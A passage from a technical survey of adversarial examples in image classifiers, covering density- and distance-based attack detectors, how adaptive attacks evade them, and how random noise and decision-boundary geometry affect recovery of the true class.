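Athalye and colleagues attribute the failure to a fault in the attack. The attack had no limit on the size of the perturbation, so it could in principle have replaced the image with a natural photograph of another class, which would pass the detector. Since it failed, it must have become stuck. They blame the nearest-neighbour step. The gradient shows how to change the distances to the current neighbours, but those neighbours change as the image moves, and a direction that helped with the old set may not help with the new one.

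They got past the detector without using its score, by attacking only the classifier and optimising for high confidence in the wrong class. With no pixel value changed by more than 0.015, about half the usual limit on CIFAR-10, the network's accuracy fell to 2%. The detector classified 97% of the attacked images as benign, compared with 98% of unmodified test images. Ma and colleagues had told them that the measure was meant for studying adversarial examples, not as a defence.

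A defender could try to fix this by training on confident attacks. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, tested this with five values of κ, the attack's confidence margin. They trained a separate detector for each value, using only attacks at that value, and another on a mixture of attacks at all five. The table shows their results for the L2 Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10.

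| κ | Area under the curve, same κ in training | Detection rate, same κ in training | Detection rate, mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 89.2% | 44.6% |
| 10 | 93.9% | 65.4% | 43.1% |
| 20 | 83.2% | 43.2% | 42.7% |
| 30 | 82.9% | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| 40 | 82.9% | 40.4% | 41.7% |

Even a detector trained on the same attack at the same confidence missed more than half of the attacked images at κ = 20 and above. The study does not report the false positive rate for these detection rates, but the area under the curve, which does not depend on a threshold, also fell. Mixed training halved the detection rate at κ = 0 and did not meaningfully improve it at higher values. One possible reason is that a logistic regression has to fit a single rule to all the examples, while images near the boundary have different neighbourhoods from images deep inside the wrong class.

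Lu and colleagues also used the elastic-net attack, which adds the sum of the absolute pixel changes to the quantity being minimised. Even at κ = 0, a detector trained on this attack detected only 43% or 65% of the attack's images on CIFAR-10, depending on the rule for choosing the final image.

They also generated adversarial images against one network and tested them on another. On CIFAR-10, the second network still classified most of these images correctly, so the low detection rates are little evidence of a weakness in the detector. On MNIST, however, elastic-net images with κ = 40 reduced the second network's accuracy to about 2%, and the detector found only 31% of them.

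The kernel density score also weakens as confidence rises. Pang and colleagues found that its area under the curve on their ordinary CIFAR-10 network fell from 95.3% to 75.4% with κ = 10. But the score reached 100% against an iterative attack with a fixed budget, whose images were so extreme that the network was more confident about them than about any clean image. These figures would fit a picture in which minimum-norm attacks stop short of the wrong class's cluster, moderately confident ones land inside it, and very strong ones overshoot it. These studies don't report the feature-space distances that would test this directly.

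### A training loss that leaves less room for attacks

Pang and colleagues kept the density detector and changed how the network learns its features. Ordinary training rewards a high probability for the true class and doesn't control how the remaining probability is divided. Two cat pictures may both get 99% for "cat" while one has "dog" in second place and the other has "truck". Their features can then be far apart, and a detector that accepts both has to accept a wide region of feature space.

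Their reverse cross-entropy loss trains the network to assign equal probability to every wrong class and none to the right one. With ten classes, the target for a cat picture is zero for "cat" and one ninth for each other class. After training, they reverse the sign of every logit, so that "cat" becomes the highest and the other nine are nearly equal. Clean images of a class then lie close to a thin set in feature space. To resemble a clean dog picture, an attacked cat picture needs equal logits for all nine classes other than "dog", including "cat". A minimum-norm attack leaves the "cat" logit just below the "dog" logit, so the attacked picture stands out from clean dog pictures.

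The change did not reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10, where test error was 7.0%, compared with 7.1% for ordinary training. The area under the curve for the density score rose from 95.3% to 98.2% against the Carlini-Wagner attack, and from 75.4% to 91.8% when the attack used κ = 10. It fell slightly for the fast gradient sign method, from 99.7% to 98.0%.

The method was also tested against the adaptive attack with the density penalty. On MNIST, 77% of the attacked images failed to reach the median training density. On CIFAR-10, only 12% failed, although the average perturbation had to be about three times as long as on the ordinary network. The paper describes the resulting noise as visible to people and argues that such images are no longer strictly adversarial. But the reported size of the noise corresponds to an L2 length of about 0.85, only about half the maximum that an L-infinity budget of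 8/255 allows. By the usual standard for PGD attacks, the defence made the attack harder but did not prevent it.

In a further test, the adaptive attack had to reach a confidence margin of κ = 5, and none of its images reached the median density. This happened even with the ordinary network, against which the attack had almost always succeeded at κ = 0. Since the attack had no fixed limit on its perturbations, Athalye and colleagues' argument about local dimensionality applies here too, and the optimisation may have become stuck.

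### Noisy images that look like attacks

Natural images can also have a low density score. Pang and colleagues added uniform noise of size 0.04 to 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The ordinary network still classified most of them correctly, but their density scores were quite different from those of clean images. The noisy images' scores overlapped with those of saliency-map attacks and of Carlini-Wagner attacks with κ = 10, so no threshold could accept the noisy images and reject the attacks. With the reverse loss, noisy and clean images had similar scores, and the attacks' scores were distinct from both.

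This doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier tests, in which detectors distinguished attacks from noisy images fairly well. Those tests matched the noise to the attack in size, and a minimum-norm attack is very small. Uniform noise of 0.04 moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 1.3 in L2 distance, several times as far as a typical Carlini-Wagner perturbation. A density detector can distinguish an attack from equally small noise and still confuse it with the larger noise of a poor camera.

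Yousefi and Debroy (2026), in *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference*, found the same problem in a system where a small device computes a network's first layers and sends the features over a wireless link to a server, which computes the rest. An attacker can replace the features in transit, and interference can corrupt them. The detector uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input, rather than estimating density directly. The autoencoder is trained only on benign features, and the detector treats features as suspicious if the autoencoder reconstructs them badly or if they land in an unusual place in its compressed representation.

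For the VGG19 network on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, the detector detected 94.5% of the attacks over a clean link, with a false positive rate of 0.4%. Over a noisy link it detected 95.8%, but the false positive rate rose to 30.1%. If one input in a thousand is an attack, about one alarm in five is genuine over the clean link, and about one in 315 over the noisy link.

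The classifier was much less sensitive. Noise classed as severe in the study lowered its accuracy by only 0.57 percentage points. A network can learn to ignore variation that does not affect the class, while a detector that measures distance from clean data is affected by all of it. Yousefi and Debroy give the detector a description of how the noise behaves, which brings the area under the curve to as much as 90%, but under strong noise its performance is still close to guessing. The attack comes from earlier work and aims to change the server's prediction, so these results do not measure resistance to an attacker who imitates the noise.

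### Mahalanobis distance and a cleaner reference set

The kernel density score treats a shift of a given length in the same way whatever its direction in feature space. Mahalanobis distance takes the shape of the data into account. If z is the feature vector of an input, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of a class's features, the squared distance is

(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A shift of 0.5 in the first adds 0.25 to the squared distance, and the same shift in the second adds 25. The measure is therefore sensitive to small changes in directions where natural data hardly varies.

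*A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2026) applies this score to adversarial examples, machine-written text, factual errors in generated text and hidden watermarks. Earlier detectors of this kind assumed one covariance matrix for all classes, but this method estimates one for each class, made up of a shared part and a class-specific part. It scores an input by its distance to the nearest class, regardless of which class the network predicts. The kernel density detector uses only the predicted class, so it can flag an input that the network labels "dog" but that still lies among the cats, which a nearest-class rule would accept.

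The main change is to estimate covariance from only part of the reference data, because a few mislabelled or corrupted images can distort an ordinary estimate. Zhang and colleagues search each class for the subset, often half or three quarters of its samples, whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, which roughly means the most compact group. A variant discards individual feature values instead of whole samples. They prove that the estimates stay bounded as long as the share of corrupted samples in every class remains below a limit, which is close to one half for the strictest setting.

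These theorems show that the detector is robust to bad reference data, but not to an attacker who changes only the input. The squared distance is a differentiable function of the features, like the kernel density score, so the attacker can add it to the objective in the same way.

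## How class probabilities change when noise is added

Density scores compare an input with stored data, but a noise experiment requires only the classifier. The experimenter adds random noise to an image many times and records either the class or the class probabilities that the classifier assigns to each noisy copy.

Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, used noise to test whether adversarial examples are isolated points or parts of larger regions. They attacked a logistic regression (a classifier without hidden layers) and a convolutional network on MNIST, and the OverFeat network on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. For each classifier, they made 125 adversarial examples with a minimum-norm attack aimed at a randomly chosen wrong class. They classified 100 noisy copies of each adversarial example and of its original image.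 The standard deviation of the noise ranged from about 0.18 to 5.7 times that of the attack's pixel changes.

Noise had to be considerably stronger than the adversarial perturbation to move all the images out of the wrong class, especially on ImageNet. The adversarial examples were therefore not isolated points, which would lose their class under the faintest noise. The original images were much more stable than the adversarial ones. But comparing the noise with the perturbation exaggerates the size of the wrongly classified regions, because random noise moves an image only slightly in any particular direction. OverFeat's images have 146,523 pixel values, so noise as long as the perturbation typically moves an image only about 1/383 of the way back towards its original, or the same distance away from it.

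Images also differed greatly in ways the averages don't show. On ImageNet, with noise as strong as the perturbation, nearly every adversarial image either kept its wrong class in all 100 noisy copies or lost it in all of them. If 60% of all copies had the wrong class, then about 60% of the images kept it in every copy, rather than each image having a 60% chance of keeping it.

The kind of noise also mattered on ImageNet. Tabacof and Valle replaced the Gaussian noise with random values drawn from the attack's own pixel changes. This noise had the same variance but more extreme values, and it changed the class more often for both original images and adversarial examples. On MNIST the two kinds had similar effects. In *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020) later compared Gaussian noise, uniform noise and several kinds of image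 compression, and concluded that the amount of distortion matters more than its kind. The two findings are compatible because neither Gaussian nor uniform noise has many extreme values.

### The destruction rate

A noisy copy that leaves the wrong class may land in a third class instead of the true one. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) defined a measure called the destruction rate, which counts only returns to the true class. It covers images that the network classifies correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. The destruction rate of a transformation, such as adding noise, is the share of these images that the network classifies correctly again after the transformation is applied to the attacked version.

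Their main transformation was to print the images and photograph them with a phone. They attacked the Inception v3 network with the fast gradient sign method, the basic iterative method and a least-likely-class method, which takes many small steps towards the class the network considers least probable. They tested 102 randomly chosen images per setting, and another 102 for which the attack had succeeded with high confidence (a probability of at least 80%).

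| Attack | Random images, budget 4/255 | Confident, 4/255 | Random images, 16/255 | Confident, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 46.7% | 32.4% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| Basic iterative | 52.4% | 77.5% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Least likely class | 90.3% | 91.9% | 72.2% | 87.5% |

High-confidence attacks made with the fast method were more likely to still fool the network after being photographed, as expected if higher confidence means a greater distance from the decision boundary. High-confidence attacks made with the iterative methods were less likely to. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the iterative methods reach high confidence through subtle, interdependent pixel changes, and that photographing the image destroys these changes. The selection may also have favoured pictures that the network recognises easily, which might return to their true class more easily.

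They separately tested digital transformations on 1,000 images with a budget of 16/255. With Gaussian noise, blur or JPEG compression, the destruction rate for the iterative attacks reached 80% to 90% in some cases, but never 100%. Changes in brightness and contrast destroyed less than 5% of the fast and basic iterative examples and less than 20% of the least-likely-class ones.

An attacker can make noise less likely to restore the correct class. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes attacks designed to withstand Gaussian noise. Images from these attacks were also still misclassified after rotation, blur and JPEG compression more often than images from ordinary attacks.

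### The true class gains, but does not win

The destruction rate depends only on whether the true class has the highest probability. Roth and colleagues plotted the class probabilities as they increased the noise. Their standard set-up on CIFAR-10 was a seven-layer convolutional network with 93.8% accuracy on clean images, attacked by 20 steps of PGD at the default budget of 8/255. The attack in the plot was untargeted.

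At the adversarial example, the wrong class has nearly all the probability. Adding noise raises the probability of the true class more than that of any third class, but never makes the true class the most likely. According to Roth and colleagues, this is why noise alone does not generally restore the correct classification.

Noise can change the logits a lot without changing the prediction. Suppose the logits at an adversarial example are 12 for the wrong class, 4 for the true class and 3 for a third class, which gives the true class a probability of 0.03%. If noise changes the logits to 7, 6 and 3.5, the probability rises to 26% for the true class and only 2% for the third, but the wrong class still leads with 72%. The log-odds of the true class against the wrong class have risen from −8 to −1. Roth and colleagues base [their detector](#) on this kind of change.

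The network's features showed a matching pattern. Noise moved an attacked image's features towards the true class and away from the wrong one more strongly than it moved a natural image's features towards any other class.

Because these curves average over many images, they can hide cases where noise restores the correct class. If noise completely restored 40% of images and left the other 60% in the wrong class, the average probability of the true class would be 40%, and the curve would never show it as the most likely class.

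### How to read the adversarial cone

Roth and colleagues also mapped the true class's probability around an original x and its adversarial example x + δ. The map is made as follows:

1. Draw a random vector n at right angles to the perturbation δ and of about the same length.
2. Compute the true class's probability at the points x + tδ + sn, with t running from −1 to 2 and s from −1 to 1.
3. Repeat this for many random vectors n and average the probabilities at each pair (t, s).

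On the map, the original is at t = 0, s = 0 and the adversarial example is at t = 1, s = 0. The true class has a low probability in a cone-shaped area around the adversarial example, and that probability rises when moving sideways out of the cone. Roth and colleagues therefore describe the adversarial example as statistically "surrounded" by the true class.

The effect occurs because the image leaves the narrow set of directions in which the attack works, not because it moves closer to the original. The point at t = 1, s = 1 is about 1.4 times as far from the original as the adversarial example is, because the sideways step is added at a right angle.

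"Surrounded" describes an average over directions. An average probability of 50% for the true class could mean that every direction gives 50%, or that half give 100% and half give 0%. The map's left and right halves match because n and −n are equally likely, so the symmetry is not evidence about the region's shape. The map shows only the true class's probability, and a rise in that probability does not mean that the true class overtakes the wrong one. The map also covers only small noise, because its sideways steps are no longer than the perturbation. For a budget of 8/255, this corresponds to Gaussian noise of at most about 0.03 per pixel value.

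### When the true class comes out on top

Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, found the same cone on CIFAR-10 with a different network and attack, but in their curves the true class is the most probable over a range of noise levels. Dziedzic and Krishnan found even stronger recovery from attacks tuned to stay as close as possible to the original image. These attacks reduced accuracy to zero, and a suitable amount of noise raised it to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet, compared with 93.6% and 76.1% on clean images without noise.

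| CIFAR-10 experiment | Roth and colleagues | Hosseini and colleagues | Dziedzic and Krishnan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 7-layer CNN | ResNet-56 | ResNet-18 |
| Attack | PGD, untargeted | PGD, targeted, Carlini-Wagner loss with κ = 50 | PGD and Carlini-Wagner, untargeted |
| Perturbation | up to 8/255 | up to 8/255 | as small as possible |
| True class under noise | gains, never leads | leads over a range of noise | restored in most images |

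According to Dziedzic and Krishnan, noise restores the correct classification when it is strong enough to overwhelm the perturbation but weak enough to leave the picture recognisable. An attacker can eliminate this range of useful noise levels by making the perturbation larger. Perturbation size may explain why Dziedzic and Krishnan's result differs from that of Roth and colleagues, but it does not explain the result of Hosseini and colleagues, who used the same perturbation budget as Roth and colleagues, 8/255.

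The confidence setting does not offer an easy explanation either. A margin of κ = 50 should make the wrong class harder to dislodge.

The noise scales in the two studies are difficult to match. Hosseini and colleagues added Gaussian noise of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 to pixels ranging from −1 to 1, equivalent to 0.005, 0.05, 0.5 and 5 on the usual 0 to 1 scale, and clipped the results to the valid range. Roth and colleagues plotted multiples of a random noise vector. A difference in scale would shift a curve sideways, but it would not stop the true class from becoming the most probable at some noise level, provided that the plot covered enough of the range.

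The choice of target is a more promising explanation. According to *On the reversibility of adversarial attacks* (2022), an untargeted attack usually ends in a class that the network already considered likely for the original image. If a cat is misclassified as a dog, for example, "dog" may remain a plausible class after noise has disrupted the perturbation. A target chosen in advance may be much less plausible for the image, so the true class can regain the highest probability. The results of Kurakin and colleagues fit this account. Their two iterative attacks used the same network, limit on perturbation size and number of steps, but images aimed at the least likely class returned to the true class far more often than images from the other attack.

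The losses also treat the true class differently. Untargeted PGD usually maximises the loss for the true class, so it keeps lowering that class's logit relative to the top class's. The targeted loss of Hosseini and colleagues raises the target's logit and lowers whichever other logit is highest. Once the true class's logit has fallen to the level of another non-target class's, this loss no longer lowers it in particular, so noise may have a smaller gap to close. Because the two experiments also differ in network and number of attack steps, they cannot show how much either factor contributes.

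Hosseini and colleagues also built an attack whose images are designed to respond to noise as natural images do. These images show no cone, and the true class never becomes the most probable, so the pattern is specific to particular attacks rather than a property of adversarial examples in general.

The number of classes also matters, because with only two, an image that leaves the wrong class must enter the correct one. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, studied networks that classify chest X-rays, brain scans and photographs of the retina as "healthy" or "diseased". Gaussian noise of about 3% shifted predictions for clean images slightly and in no fixed direction, but moved predictions for attacked images back towards the original class.

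### Persistence

The curves so far follow the true class. Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Classification*, whose journal version appeared in 2025, instead measured how much noise an image can take before it loses its current class, right or wrong. They call an image x (γ, σ)-stable if

P[C(x + η) = C(x)] ≥ γ,

where C is the classifier and η is Gaussian noise of size σ. The γ-persistence of x is the largest noise size below which x is always stable. With γ = 0.7, the value used in most of the experiments, it is roughly the noise at which 30% of copies have changed class. To estimate it, Bell and colleagues start with one noise size that is too small and one that is too large, test the midpoint, and keep halving the interval.

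If the nearest boundary were flat and no other boundary mattered, an image at distance d from it would have a 0.7-persistence of about 1.9d. Roth and colleagues measured average distances of 0.27 for original images and 0.37 for adversarial examples, which would give persistences of 0.51 and 0.71. The adversarial examples would then be more persistent, but Bell and colleagues found the reverse for most of their networks. This suggests that [the shape of the region](#) matters as well as the distance to its nearest edge.

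The MNIST comparison used 300 natural and 300 adversarial images for each of 14 networks, six of which are in the table. The perturbation size is the typical change per pixel, so it is on the same scale as the noise.

| MNIST network | Test accuracy | Perturbation | Persistence, natural | Persistence, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, weak regularisation | 92.1% | 0.123 | 0.93 | 1.68 |
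| One layer, strong regularisation | 86.9% | 0.278 | 1.92 | 12.22 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 97.3% | 0.086 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Convolutional, 4 channels | 97.4% | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.027 |
| Convolutional, 32 channels | 99.0% | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.084 |
| Convolutional, 512 channels | 99.2% | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.093 |

In the larger convolutional networks, natural images withstood about nine times as much noise as adversarial ones. Even so, 70% of the noisy copies of adversarial images kept their wrong class when the noise was nearly as strong as the perturbation. This agrees with Tabacof and Valle's finding that adversarial images are not isolated points.

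The order reversed in the one-layer networks. Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, made them harder to fool, and Bell and colleagues explain that the attack then had to change the image so much that the result was often more stable than a natural image. A few extreme cases may have greatly raised the average of 12.22, since noise of that size would completely obscure a picture with pixel values from 0 to 1. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) also reports a reversal in CLIP, a network that matches images with text, where small noise moves the features of attacked images slightly less than those of clean ones, but larger noise moves them more.

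Bell and colleagues attacked ImageNet photographs of goldfinches, targeting 28 randomly selected classes. On AlexNet, average persistence was 0.0155 for natural images and 0.0049 for adversarial ones, a ratio of about 3. On VGG16, the averages were 0.0146 and 0.0011, a ratio of about 13. The ratios are more informative than the values. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise of 0.0146 is less than four of the 255 brightness steps, which is surprisingly little to disturb the classification of a natural photograph.

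They also measured persistence along the straight line from a goldfinch to an adversarial example that VGG16 labelled "indigo bunting", another bird. Persistence dropped sharply around the decision boundary and stayed low beyond it. If the boundary were flat, persistence would fall to zero at the crossing and then rise symmetrically on the other side. The asymmetry indicates that the boundary bends around the adversarial example, so other classes occupy more of the space around it.

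Noise can displace the wrong class when persistence is low, but the true class will not necessarily replace it. When Bell and colleagues added increasing noise to the adversarial goldfinch, "indigo bunting" soon lost its lead and "goldfinch" returned, but only over a short range of noise before other classes took over. For two further attacks on the same photograph, one on AlexNet and one aimed at "alligator lizard" on VGG16, "goldfinch" was not the most frequent class at any noise level.

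## The geometry that decides whether random noise can undo an attack

Results vary across experiments on how often noise returns an attacked image to its true class. The shape of the wrongly classified region can explain much of this variation, because noise that does almost nothing near a flat boundary can restore the true class for nearly every noisy copy of an image near a slightly curved one.

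### A flat boundary

Suppose an adversarial example lies at a distance t past a flat boundary, with the true class on the other side. Only movement towards or away from the boundary matters, and in that direction Gaussian noise of size s shifts the image by a random amount with standard deviation s. A noisy copy returns to the true class if the shift goes towards the boundary and is longer than t. The probability of this is

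Φ(−t/s),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. The table uses t = 0.37, the average distance that Roth and colleagues measured from an adversarial example to the nearest boundary.

| Noise size s | t/s | Copies that return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.7 | 0.01% |
| 0.37 | 1 | 16% |
| 1 | 0.37 | 36% |

The share stays below one half at every noise level and approaches it only as the noise grows without limit. Noise of size 1 is as large as the whole range of pixel values, so a real picture would be unrecognisable long before then. The wrong class always keeps more than half of the copies, so the true class can't get the most copies, however many classes there are. Classifying more copies gives a more precise estimate of the share but doesn't change it.

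### Narrow regions

Now suppose that the wrong class occupies a flat slab of width w, with the true class on both sides. An input at the centre leaves the slab if the noise shifts it by more than w/2 in either direction, which has a probability of 2Φ(−w/(2s)). The true class wins a majority when the noise size s exceeds about 0.74w. When s equals w, the probability is about 62%.

An image at the edge of the slab, where a minimum-norm attack would leave it, returns to the true class even more often. With s = w, half of its noisy copies cross the near side and another 16% cross the far side. If the far side belongs to a third class, however, an image at the centre returns to the true class in only 31% of copies, while 38% keep the wrong class.

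If the wrong region is a slab with walls 0.37 from the centre on either side, noise needs a size of about 0.55 to push most copies out, which is far too strong for a photograph. Smaller noise is enough if there are walls in many directions. Suppose the region is instead a cube with walls 0.37 away on both sides in each of CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions. Noise of size 0.1 has only a 0.02% chance of pushing a copy past a wall in any one dimension, but it pushes about 48% of copies past at least one wall. At a size of 0.11, the figure is about 91%.

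### Curved boundaries

A single curved boundary can have the same effect. Noise of size 0.1 moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 5.5, nearly all of it parallel to the boundary. If the boundary bends around the image like the surface of a ball of radius R, a sideways movement of length r brings the boundary closer by about r²/(2R). Here r² is about 30.7, so that is about 15.4/R. The starting distance in the table is again 0.37.

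| Radius R | Distance left after the sideways movement | Copies that return |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (flat) | 0.37 | 0.01% |
| 60 | 0.11 | 13% |
| 41.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 30 | −0.14 (already outside) | 92% |

If the boundary bends away from the attacked image, the sideways movement caused by noise takes the image farther from the boundary, so noise restores even fewer copies than it would with a flat boundary. Two networks whose boundaries are equally far from the image could therefore respond to the same noise in opposite ways if one boundary bends toward the image and the other bends away. These bends are gentle, since even the smallest radius of curvature is greater than the distance between typical CIFAR-10 images.

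The table assumes that the boundary bends equally in every direction. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) measured the curvature for two CIFAR-10 networks at the boundary points nearest to 1,000 natural images, and found the boundary almost flat in most directions and clearly curved in a few. The sum of the curvatures over all directions determines the effect of the noise, so a few strongly curved directions can have the same effect as thousands of slightly curved ones. If only 200 directions bent, for example, their radius of curvature would have to be about 2.7 instead of 41.5 for half of the noisy copies to return to the correct class.

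Fawzi and colleagues found that this sum, expressed as an average, was negative near natural images and positive near images that a minimal attack had moved across the boundary. They used the difference to detect such attacks and estimate the original class. The change of sign means the boundary curves around one of the two images and away from the other, and Bell and colleagues' persistence measurements suggest it curves around the attacked one.

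The strongly curved directions were largely the same for different images. Fawzi and colleagues collected 200 of them and measured what fraction of a perturbation's length lay within these directions. For adversarial perturbations, the fraction was 0.64 on one network and 0.60 on the other. For random noise it was 0.25, about the value expected by chance for 200 directions out of 3,072. The networks were also much more robust to noise outside these directions than to noise within them.

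### Why random noise must be so much longer than an attack

A minimum-norm attack moves an input straight towards the decision boundary. In D dimensions, typically only about 1/√D of a random perturbation's length lies in that direction, so the perturbation must be about t√D long to move the input a distance t towards a flat boundary. On CIFAR-10, that is about 55 times the length of the shortest attack.

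Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, distinguished the two kinds of robustness for simple classifiers. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved the square-root result for flat boundaries and extended it to boundaries with limited curvature. The limit on curvature tightens as the number of dimensions grows, because the same bend has more effect over a longer sideways movement. For an image 0.27 from the boundary in 3,072 dimensions, the theorem requires a radius of curvature of at least about 4,100. It therefore does not cover the curved regions in the table above, where noise restores the true class.

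Their experiments tested a more general version of the result. They chose m random directions and searched for the shortest perturbation that combined only those. Theory predicts that it should be √(D/m) times as long as an unrestricted attack. For four networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, averaged over 1,000 images each, the measured length was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction, even when m was a hundredth of D. An attacker confined to a random 1% of the dimensions thus needs a perturbation about ten times as long as an unrestricted one. These measurements started from natural images, so they describe the boundaries around natural images, not attacked ones.

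The factor √D applies to the total length of the noise. Noise of length t√D has a size of only t per pixel value. This is the case in the second row of the flat-boundary table, where 16% of copies return. So a higher dimension doesn't in itself make noise of a given size per pixel value less effective.

*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extended the result to Gaussian noise whose strength varies with direction. The required length depends on how much of the noise points towards the boundary. If the noise is spread evenly, it must be of the order of √D times as long as the distance to the boundary, but if all of it lay along the line to the boundary, the required length would be close to that distance.

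Franceschi and colleagues also compared uniform noise with attacks measured by L-infinity distance. For a flat boundary facing a random direction, the noise must be about 0.8√D times as large as the smallest successful attack, or 44 times on CIFAR-10, up to a constant that depends on how often the noise must succeed. If that attack changes every pixel value by 1/255, the noise would need to be roughly 44/255. Their result also holds approximately for boundaries that fit between two parallel planes near the image.

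### Larger images

Datasets differ in their pictures as well as their image sizes, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of dimension. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, scaled the same photographs to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side and trained separate networks at each resolution. They then measured the smallest distortion an attack needed to fool the network on 90% of the images.

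For a ResNet-50 trained to resist attacks on images of vegetable seeds, the typical change an attack needed per pixel value fell from 4.0 to 1.7 of the 255 brightness steps as the resolution rose from 64×64 to 400×400 pixels. But the larger images have 480,000 values instead of 12,288, so the L2 length of the perturbation rose from about 1.7 to 4.6. If the decision boundaries were flat, the network would withstand about 2.6 times as much Gaussian noise per pixel value on the larger images. The same network can therefore appear less robust to attacks and more robust to noise as the images get larger.

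Some theories attribute the closeness of the boundary to high-dimensional geometry alone. Shafahi and colleagues proved that nearly every image in a high-dimensional space has an adversarial example nearby, provided that each class is spread widely enough. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume that real image classes occupy and found that it shrank at least exponentially as resolution rose. For classes this compact, the theorem's lower bound on the probability of a nearby adversarial example is below zero, so the theorem gives no information about them. Attacks still became easier at higher resolutions, and their study leaves open whether the data, the networks or both are responsible.

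### What errors in noise reveal about the nearest error

The flat-boundary formula can also be used in reverse. If a share μ of an image's noisy copies is misclassified, the distance to the nearest error is

t = −s Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give an example. With noise of size 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is only 0.23 away. On CIFAR-10 a typical noisy copy is 24 times as far away. Even a low error rate in noise thus implies an adversarial example close to the image.

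To test the formula, Ford and colleagues found the noise size that gave each test image an error rate of 1%, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were close to the prediction, for ordinary networks and those trained on noisy images. The largest deviation among these was for a CIFAR-10 network trained on attacked images, where the nearest errors were further away than predicted. An MNIST network trained the same way did not fit the formula at all. It resisted small attacks better but made no fewer errors in noise, which Ford and colleagues attribute to its boundary not being flat.

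The formula can also miss a closer class when it uses the error rate for only one class. In one example, an ImageNet network labeled 0.1% of the copies of a panda picture "miniature poodle" when noise of size 0.08 was added. The formula puts the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. But an untargeted attack reached the class "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024.

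Ford and colleagues also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds for regions of any shape. If a share μ of noisy copies, less than one half, falls in a region, then at least half of all copies lie within −s Φ⁻¹(μ) of it, where s is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. They applied the inequality to errors around clean images, but it also applies to the true class around an attacked image. If noise with s = 0.1 restores the true class in 1% of copies, at least half of the copies are within 0.23 of a point that the network classifies correctly. Many of the unsuccessful copies therefore need only a short further step, although random noise is unlikely to move them in the right direction.

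Making the noise stronger is an alternative, but it reduces accuracy. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with noise of size 0.15, and it classified only 77.5% of test images correctly in that noise, compared with 95% for an ordinary network on clean images.

### A bound on how often noise changes the class

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, start from the same flat boundary but draw the noise evenly from a ball of fixed radius ρ. If the input is at a distance t from the boundary and ρ is at least t, the probability that a random point in the ball lies on the other side is at most

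½ (1 − t²/ρ²)^(D/2).

For a CIFAR-10 image and a ball whose radius is twice the length of the shortest attack, t²/ρ² is ¼ and the bound is ½ × 0.75¹⁵³⁶, or about 10⁻¹⁹². Random sampling would almost certainly never find such a point, but an attacker who knows the direction can reach the boundary by moving half the ball's radius.

Sutton and colleagues split CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and a set of German traffic signs into two-class problems and trained a network on each. They attacked each image along the gradient of the loss, trying 256 evenly spaced lengths between 0 and 5 and keeping the shortest that succeeded. They then added 2,000 random perturbations to each vulnerable image, drawn from balls with radii 1, 2, 5 and 10 times the length of that attack. They also tested two ready-made networks on ImageNet.

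The table shows the percentage of vulnerable test images that the network misclassified after at least one of the 2,000 perturbations. For the first three datasets, the figures are medians over several pairs of classes.

| Dataset | 2 times the attack | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| Traffic signs | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
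| ImageNet, ResNet50 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 1.4% |

The table counts an image if even one of its 2,000 noisy copies is misclassified. For example, a picture of a cat changed class in 83 of its 2,000 copies (4.15%) when the noise was ten times the attack's length. A picture of an aeroplane changed class in four copies.

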